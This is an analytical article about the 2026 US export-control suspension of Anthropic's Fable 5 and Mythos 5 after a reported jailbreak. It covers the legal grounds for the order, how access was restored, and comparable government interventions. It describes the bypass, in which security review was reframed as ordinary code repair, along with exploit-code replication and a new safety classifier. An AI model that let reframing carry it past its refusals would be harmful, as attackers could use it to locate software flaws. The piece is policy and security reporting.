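The two sides' accounts of Anthropic's response are closer than they sound. The officials who spoke to Politico said that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a harsher account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying that Anthropic at first maintained that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. People close to the company say that it never refused to fix anything. None of them disputes that Anthropic kept the model running until the letter came.

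Anthropic probably could not have fixed the bypass that afternoon. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this kind of problem would take weeks of research, and Anthropic announced its fix 18 days later. The instruction to fix the bypass or withdraw the model within 90 minutes therefore amounted to an instruction to withdraw it. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model while it examined the evidence. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have avoided the whole episode, though that claim can't be tested now.

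The administration has said little about its analysis. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Perez notes that the government pointed to a demonstrated bypass but disclosed no specific national-security finding.

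### What the bypass exposed

Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it directly to review code for security problems, but did the work when they presented it as ordinary repair. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so its answers showed the researchers where the flaws were. This description comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. She told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her.

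Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used publicly known flaws and others they had planted in the code. The report discussed no new flaws in real software. She thought officials had misread it, and that any model useful to defenders must be able to do what Fable 5 did.

Moussouris says she is the only outside expert to have read the report, according to Techzine. If so, the hundred or so security professionals who signed an open letter against the controls must have relied on what she or Anthropic said about it. Their letter also argued that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is uniquely good at this, but argues in its defence that the bypass never gave access to those abilities.

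Anthropic later tested that defence by giving the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models could find the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration: the three above plus Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

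Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not mention the exploit code and described the output as a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. The exploit code also does not quite match Moussouris's description, in which the researchers needed several further steps to turn the model's output into a working demonstration. Anthropic's first account therefore made the finding sound slightly milder than its second did, although the finding is minor on either account if the replication is sound.

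The replication is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could have obtained with the same method. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its statement gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. The choice of flaws also limits the comparison. The publicly known flaws may have been in any of the models' training data, and a planted flaw may be easy to spot, so a strong model may have little room to outperform a weak one. A more informative test would use the bypass on difficult, previously unknown flaws and compare Fable 5 with the weaker models. Anthropic reports no such test, and Amazon's report apparently doesn't include one.

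Anthropic and the administration disagree partly about what to measure. Anthropic compares what an attacker could do using the bypass with what the same attacker could already do using other models, and finds no difference. The administration looks at what the model could do if its safeguards failed. One official told Axios that no other model on the market was a national-security threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and Anthropic's replication does not contradict that claim.

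The better measure depends on how likely it was that someone could widen a narrow bypass into a general one. Anthropic says that outside testers, two governments and its own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests that the chance was fairly low. But Amazon's researchers found a simple gap within about two days of the release, so the earlier testing had not covered everything.

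### The South Korean investor and other suspected motives

Officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations, which the administration approved, and later told officials it had added about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to name them, and during the delay the administration began reviewing export controls. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* attributes this account to unnamed officials who spoke to the Washington Post.

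Wired identified one of the additions as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. OraCore's *SK Telecom's Anthropic tie became a policy flashpoint* reports that the company invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023.

People on both sides confirm that Anthropic cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos before the June order. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls at the time, but a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without any such threat, which is consistent with Wired's reporting.

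The evidence against SK Telecom itself looks weak. The company earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. Its statement that it has no ties to China is not strictly accurate, since it still lists an investment of roughly $17 million in a joint venture it formed with the state-owned operator China Unicom. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy, and Tom's Hardware attributes the security concern to those interests.

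It is less clear whether any of this caused the order of 12 June. Albergotti cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the bypass. Nolan, summarizing Albergotti's article, writes that the group had already used Amazon's bypass, a more alarming claim that is not in the article. A person close to Anthropic also told Wired that the company saw SK Telecom's access and Amazon's findings as separate issues, according to *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

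Herrera and Nolan, again citing the Post, add that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. If that is true, Amazon's report may have been more the trigger for the order than the reason for it. The form of the order fits this reading. Americans can use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can, so a ban on foreign nationals makes much more sense as a response to worries about foreign access than as a response to a jailbreak. But officials in a hurry may simply have used a power they already had.

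Some critics suspected that the June order was revenge. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between the two orders. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that each passing day vindicated the Pentagon's earlier break with the company, which made the denial harder to believe. His post shows that he was pleased, but it isn't evidence that he had any part in the decision.

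### The terms on which access returned

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Two days later the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. One difficulty was that officials gave different conditions for lifting the suspension. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the bypass could settle the matter. Another said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could work on a patch but had no control over the government's security work. According to other press accounts, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible.

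On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

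Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the government had approved more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic called them a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users by name.

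The department lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick confirmed this on X and wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and the company promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. When the controls ended, Mythos 5 had been restored only for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its other partners at home and abroad.

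The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too sketchy to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks unreported ones.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many more, but even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the bypass and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 bypass attempts and interrupt about 10,000 legitimate jobs. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders and waste computing power.

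Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code in Anthropic's own tests. Unless that model's safeguards refuse the request, the fix only moves the work from one model to another. If Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed nothing special, the new classifier probably adds little security against this technique, and it also flags harmless requests. The classifier is much more useful if the administration was right to fear that somebody could extend the method.

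Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is paraphrasing and quotes no CAISI document. If the paraphrase is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as a national-security problem. The two positions are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the testers' view is in tension with Kessler's suggestion that CAISI's work led to the order.

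Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly, share threat intelligence before publishing it, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department, but most of the publicly known terms come from Anthropic's announcement.

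Perez sees the staged return as a structured reopening conditioned on evidence, which existing laws on stopping AI systems barely address. That may be too generous, because outsiders cannot tell what standard the evidence had to meet. When Mythos 5 came back, Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns, and the classifier's results became public only on the day the controls ended. Officials may well have seen good evidence in private.

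It is also unclear whether the controls were necessary to get the fix. Anthropic had said that it would keep updating its classifiers as it learned of new jailbreaks, and it might have trained the same classifier with Fable 5 still on sale. We also don't know whether an attacker would have used the bypass in the meantime. GPT-5.5 is the closest comparison, because it stayed available throughout and could reproduce Amazon's findings, but it lacked the more advanced abilities that officials feared a wider bypass would unlock. In their August letter, the senators asked the administration for its criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting such restrictions, and for the legal authority behind them.

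## The legal basis for cutting off access to a running model

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, the department did not release the letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Nobody seriously disputes that the department may send such letters. But this one could require a licence only if a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export, and that is in doubt.

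### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Administration Regulations cover most American goods, software and technology with civilian uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Many covered items need no licence. The bureau can add a licence requirement for everyone by amending the regulations, or for one company by sending it a letter.

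A letter needs no public rulemaking because it applies an existing rule. In January 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) introduced the rule used in this case, which lets the bureau inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public and lets courts review their decisions.

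The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler, the bureau's head, told the House in July that they need not approve an is-informed letter. S&P Global reported that the June order had no interagency review.

The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters usually concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons work, and that a public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person in the world.

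Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's website, and the requirement would last until another letter changed it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. But the bureau reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so the requirement was close to a ban.

### Military intelligence and a ban on all foreigners

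The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is section 744.22 of the regulations, which covers military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence users in such countries obtaining the models. Harvard Law Review finds the section an odd basis for an order that covered all foreign persons, and notes that the letter identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

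The department can reasonably point to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, under which it can require a licence where there is a risk of "diversion" to a military-intelligence user. The user has to be connected with a listed country, but the export doesn't have to go there first. A Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Canada, and Anthropic could not reliably tell who its customers were.

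This answer is too broad, because someone could divert almost any online service in the same way. The section also refers to a licence for "specific exports", which is a strange description of everything a foreigner might do with a general-purpose model.

The definition of a military-intelligence end use also poses a difficulty. It covers work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other military items, so breaking into a company's network may not qualify. However, the section separately covers exports for a military-intelligence end user, meaning an organisation such as Russia's GRU, whatever the purpose. The department would have a stronger case if it relied on the user rather than the use. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of any finding about end use, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application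 of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### Interim controls on emerging technology

The second ground is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a provision of the 2018 Act on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, the department may impose interim controls on these technologies "by informing a person that a license is required for export", which strongly supports the form of the June order.

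The provision applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. Several agencies must take part and consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must include a period for public comment.

The four House members asked whether the department had followed the required process before it treated the two models as emerging technologies. Kessler's testimony suggests that it had not, at least for these models. The department might reply that the government had already identified AI as a category. It would then have to show when the government did so and that the category was specific enough to include a hosted model three days after its release.

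Even for technology that has gone through the process, the statute requires the department to consider which countries are already subject to restrictions and the likely users and uses. A control that treats Canada the same as China is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Section 4817 also forbids the department to use this power over anything that the sanctions statute protects, which includes the free flow of "informational materials" such as books and films. By citing § 4817, the department arguably made itself subject to that limit. Harvard Law Review says the export regulations lack such a limit, which may be true of the regulations as a whole. It is uncertain whether the limit helps Anthropic's customers, because sanctions officials apply the protection to material that already exists, and a model writes its answer only after somebody asks.

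### What a user receives

Suppose the claims handler who asks Fable 5 to summarise an insurance policy is a Canadian citizen working temporarily in Chicago. The handler is a foreign person under the regulations, which exempt permanent residents but not temporary workers. The model runs on a server in Virginia and returns three paragraphs about flood damage. The legal question is whether anyone has exported anything in this exchange.

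The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

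Nothing has left the country in the Chicago example, so the department must show that there was a release. If the handler goes home to Toronto and asks again, the department must show that an item crossed the border. In both cases, whether it can do so depends on what it says it is controlling: the weights, the model's answers, or any use of the model.

Model weights are the easiest case because Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both regard them as technology. A company exports them if it copies them to a data centre abroad. Sending technology with strong end-to-end encryption generally does not count as an export, but the weights have to be decrypted before the model can run. Giving a copy to a foreign engineer at Anthropic would probably be a deemed export.

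A control on weights would therefore affect some of Anthropic's staff and possibly its cloud partners, but not the claims handler, whether in Chicago or Toronto, because users of a hosted model never receive the weights.

Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing or using a controlled item, so detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory avoids the problem that users never see the model's weights, because the model has plainly released an answer to the person who reads it.

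It also covers much less than the June order did. The regulations do not apply to information outside the definition of technology, such as three paragraphs about flood damage. They generally do not apply to published information either, which would exclude an answer that only repeats a public report of a software flaw. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models but did not mention their outputs or any controlled item those outputs might help to build.

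The department could defend a ban on all use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thinks it would have to, and the argument would then depend on how serious the bypass was, which is disputed. But past statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security make even this defense difficult. According to Harvard Law Review, when the bureau adopted the current definitions in its 2016 *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, it explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release. An answer that nobody has yet requested involves at most potential access, so it would not count as a release.

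**Any use of the model.** The letter appears to rest on this last and broadest theory, that the claims handler receives Fable 5 itself by using it. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The customer rents the use of a machine, or of software running on it, but receives neither. A hosted model fits that description closely.

The theory would greatly affect employers, because under the regulations anyone who causes a release to another person needs the same authorisation as an exporter. If using a model counted as a release, the insurance company might need a licence before giving its Canadian employee the internal tool. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their foreign staff could access the models indirectly, including through automated workflows.

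### Copying a model through its answers

The best argument for treating use of a model as a release of its technology is probably based on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted its models' abilities this way. If a model trained on enough answers can do much of what the original does, the department could argue that access gradually releases the technology.

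Harvard Law Review compares this with the treatment of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can often work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

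The comparison is limited because the exclusion covers only transfers to foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. But the Toronto user of a hosted model does not receive object code either. The distillation argument would also justify restricting more models than the department seems to want, because people can distil any hosted model, and the order did not restrict Anthropic's other models or any of its rivals' models. A rule aimed at distillation would more naturally restrict the volume or pattern of requests than stop one person from summarising an insurance policy.

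The department could cite a December 2024 rule on software keys, which Harvard Law Review does not discuss. Under the rule, a key that lets someone use software needs the same export authorisation as the software. An API key lets someone use a model, so the department could argue that issuing one to a foreigner requires a licence whenever the model does.

This argument at least has some basis in the rule's text, but the wording fits API keys poorly. The rule describes software licence keys, which unlock a program or a device, whereas an API key identifies a customer to a service. The rule also refers to software and hardware, while the usual theory treats weights as technology. A court would have to accept that the model is software under this rule and technology under the others.

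Anthropic would also have had problems in court. According to Harvard Law Review, it might have relied on the exception for published software, which covers software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Fable 5 was on general sale, but subscribers could not pass the model on because they never had a copy. The exception would apply only if using a model counts as receiving it, which is the department's own theory. Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, so the exception would not have covered it either way.

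### Other powers the government might have used

Some export rules restrict what Americans do, whether or not anything crosses a border. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security prohibits Americans from certain activities that support military-intelligence users. If Anthropic knowingly served such a user, this rule might apply even without an export. That would justify cutting off that user, but could hardly justify cutting off every foreigner.

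Sanctions law is broader in that the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so Treasury officials would not have to argue that a service is a transfer of technology. But the protection for informational materials applies to sanctions, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. According to Harvard Law Review, this route is even weaker than the one the Commerce Department took.

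### From chips to weights

Until 2025, American export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips and the machines that make them. In January of that year, the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new entry for these weights on the control list, 4E091.

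The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to reach it. The threshold did not measure a model's safeguards, so a jailbreak would not have affected whether a model reached it. But developers could use it to work out in advance whether they would need a licence, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026.

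According to the National Law Review, the rule also presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese AI development would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights. The drafters tied their regulation of these services to weights that a customer might take away, which is some evidence that they did not consider use of a remote computer to be an export by itself.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review all describe the new policy as a rescission.

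The announcement did not legally repeal the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Commerce Department had only begun repealing it, and that the rule "remains legally in effect" until the department finishes (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's April 2026 copy of the regulations still contains the provisions on model weights. The department sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

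The department therefore had a published control on frontier models when it wrote to Anthropic, but had promised not to use it. The control list still had an entry for model weights, which may have covered Anthropic's models, depending on how much computing power the company used to train them. Harvard Law Review's view that the department could not easily have put the models on the list rests on the mistaken premise that this entry no longer existed. Relying on the entry would have been politically awkward, since the department had called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It would also have had limited effect, because a control on weights does not cover people who only send prompts.

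### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing that gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate a foreign person's use of controlled items through a network connection such as the internet, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, with only Republicans opposed, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

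Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had no need to pass it. The bill's passage is fair evidence of what many members believed, but legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about what existing law covers, and judges tend to be wary of using a later bill to interpret an older statute.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. If enacted, the bill would settle much of the argument about access from then on, but it would not by itself set a standard or procedure for deciding which models are too dangerous for foreigners to use. Separate bills to create a new AI regulator try to do that.

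### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order. It also asked the judge to restore its access in the meantime, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026).

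Because Congress restricted ordinary judicial review of export controls, a plaintiff must mostly argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer suing the US government, says it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute behind most sanctions (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion also argues in its complaint that access is not a release and that the model and its answers may be informational materials.

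Press accounts disagree about whether Legion is American or Canadian, which could matter a good deal. The regulations treat a company incorporated abroad as a foreign person, so the order would have applied directly to Legion if it is Canadian. If it is American, it remained legally free to use Fable 5, and the government could say that Anthropic chose to cut it off. Legion would answer that Anthropic had no practical alternative.

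A week after Legion sued, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to remedy, but they make exceptions when a defendant could easily resume the conduct, or when the conduct tends to end before a court can rule. Legion could argue for an exception by citing Kessler's July warning to other developers and the fact that the suspension lasted less than three weeks. No ruling or dismissal has been publicly reported.

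The government has not given up its interpretation. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of diversion risks, and he still referred to exports and deemed exports of the two models. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. No Commerce rule on access to hosted models is known to have followed, so developers preparing a release still do not know whether the department will treat their foreign users as recipients of an export.

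### Authority, motive and effect

A court could decide from these texts whether the department had the authority it claimed, but the texts are poor evidence of why officials used it. Officials could have signed the same letter whether they wanted to punish the company, as some critics suspected, or sincerely feared Chinese intelligence. The phrase "unacceptable risk" adds little evidence of their motive, because the regulation requires that wording. It also doesn't indicate how likely diversion was or how much damage it would cause.

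A restriction's legal validity also does not reliably predict its practical effect. The AI Diffusion Rule is still law, but the department acts as if it were not. Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, since the government has five years to bring a case and could change its position. The June letter had a much weaker legal basis than a published rule, yet Anthropic obeyed it the same evening, before any court could have ruled on the meaning of "release".

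## Other government interventions compared

In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 after its release, by formal order, because of a reported flaw. Later that month, it limited an OpenAI model before release through an informal request. Other governments have blocked chatbots over privacy or harmful images. The table compares the Fable 5 suspension with seven other interventions. The last one, a reported request about cryptography research, is not strictly an access restriction because it did not limit who could use a model.

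| Case | Trigger | Instrument | Notice given | Who lost access | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, June 2026 | Reported jailbreak | Export-control letter | Hours | All users | 19 days for Fable 5 | Negotiated fix |
| GPT-5.6, US, June 2026 | Expected hacking ability | Informal request | About a month of talks, but stricter limits than OpenAI expected | Everyone except about 20 organisations had to wait | 13 days | Government testing, then general release |
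| Anthropic's designation, US, February 2026 | Refusal of a contract term | Procurement exclusion | Three-day ultimatum | Federal agencies and military contractors | 27 days for the widest bans; Pentagon exclusion continues | Conflicting court rulings, with a rehearing request pending |
| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory answers about personal data | Data-protection order | Two days after the first questions | Users in Italy | No end date set | No settlement known |
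| DeepSeek, South Korea, February 2025 | Privacy failings | Regulator's recommendation | About two weeks of inquiries | New users of the app | About ten weeks | Revised privacy policy |
| Grok, Indonesia, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Blocking order | Days | Users in Indonesia | About three weeks | Conditional return after written commitments |
| Grok, Malaysia, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Blocking order | Eight days after the first formal notice | Users in Malaysia | 12 days | New safeguards |
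| Cryptography research, US, 2026 | Laboratories' own reports of fast progress | Reported informal request | Not public | No users | Not public | Disputed |

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The request to limit the release came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

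On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 organisations access through its API and its programming tool, Codex. ChatGPT users had to wait.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI described sending names to the government and receiving feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, writes that the government approved access customer by customer. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval.

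The White House denies that companies need government permission to release models. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This may be true if nobody issued a formal approval. But Anthropic had lost two products to a government order two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

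A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while generating about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Chrome and Firefox code, however, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

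OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models High in cybersecurity on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI says Sol does not reach the top level, Critical. "Mythos-like" has no such definition, so another developer could not have used the phrase to work out whether its next model would need the same treatment. The restriction came before the release, but it was still reactive because there was no published standard.

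OpenAI accepted the limits because it thought they offered the best route to a wide release within weeks. But it wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, companies, foreign partners and people who defend networks. The company had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the point about defenders deserves an answer. A short delay does defenders little harm if attackers have to wait for the same model, but more if attackers already have a comparable one, such as an open-weight model.

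CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios reported on 7 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, while Techopedia puts the clearance 12 days after the preview began, which would be 8 July. OpenAI then began to widen the preview worldwide, and general release followed on 9 July.

It is hard to tell what the 13 days achieved. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a back-and-forth with the administration, and that he called the government's technical abilities impressive. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) could not establish whether any of the changes affected the models themselves. IT Brief UK reported that, at the general release, OpenAI also said it was taking further steps to restrict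 access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. Those steps would fit the government's worries about foreign access to Mythos, but OpenAI may have planned them anyway.

### Sparing existing users and choosing the first ones

Restricting a model before release harms users less, mainly because they have not yet built anything on it. A company that had moved its claims tool to Fable 5 had to switch models, while one waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using GPT-5.5. The earlier illustration of the effects of acting late assumed that users lose 10 units from a week's delay and 25 from a week's suspension. At those rates, they would lose about 19 units from a 13-day delay and about 46 from a 13-day suspension.

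Some people did lose access to GPT-5.6. A few outsiders had been testing it for months, and one of them, Theo Browne of the chatbot company T3 Chat, complained on X about the period after "we lost access". In the post as Axios quotes it, Browne does not say why the access ended. Even if the government's request was the cause, the number of people affected must have been tiny compared with the number of Fable 5 users.

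The drawback is that officials have to decide who gets access first. Suppose two security companies compete to check banks' software, and only one is in the preview. That company can offer a better service for 13 days, and in that time it may sign contracts that last for years. If officials choose well, the head start benefits the public, because the operators of power grids and payment systems can repair their software before attackers get the model.

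Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened because, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out, OpenAI did not disclose the organisations' names or types. There is no public evidence that officials favoured anyone, but favouritism would have left little evidence.

Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan see this as licensing without the usual protections. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complains that it has no consistent rules. A company left off the list had no published criteria to cite and nobody to appeal to. Publishing the criteria would partly answer this objection, even if the names stayed secret for security reasons.

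The digital-rights group EFF also complains that other models with offensive abilities similar to those of Anthropic's model faced no export controls. The GPT-5.6 request weakens the claim that the government singled out one company, since OpenAI's model was restricted too. It does not refute the claim, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a legal order with criminal penalties. That difference might reflect favouritism, but it might also reflect that Fable 5 was already on sale with a reported bypass and that officials believed they had tried asking first.

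### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, and the company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

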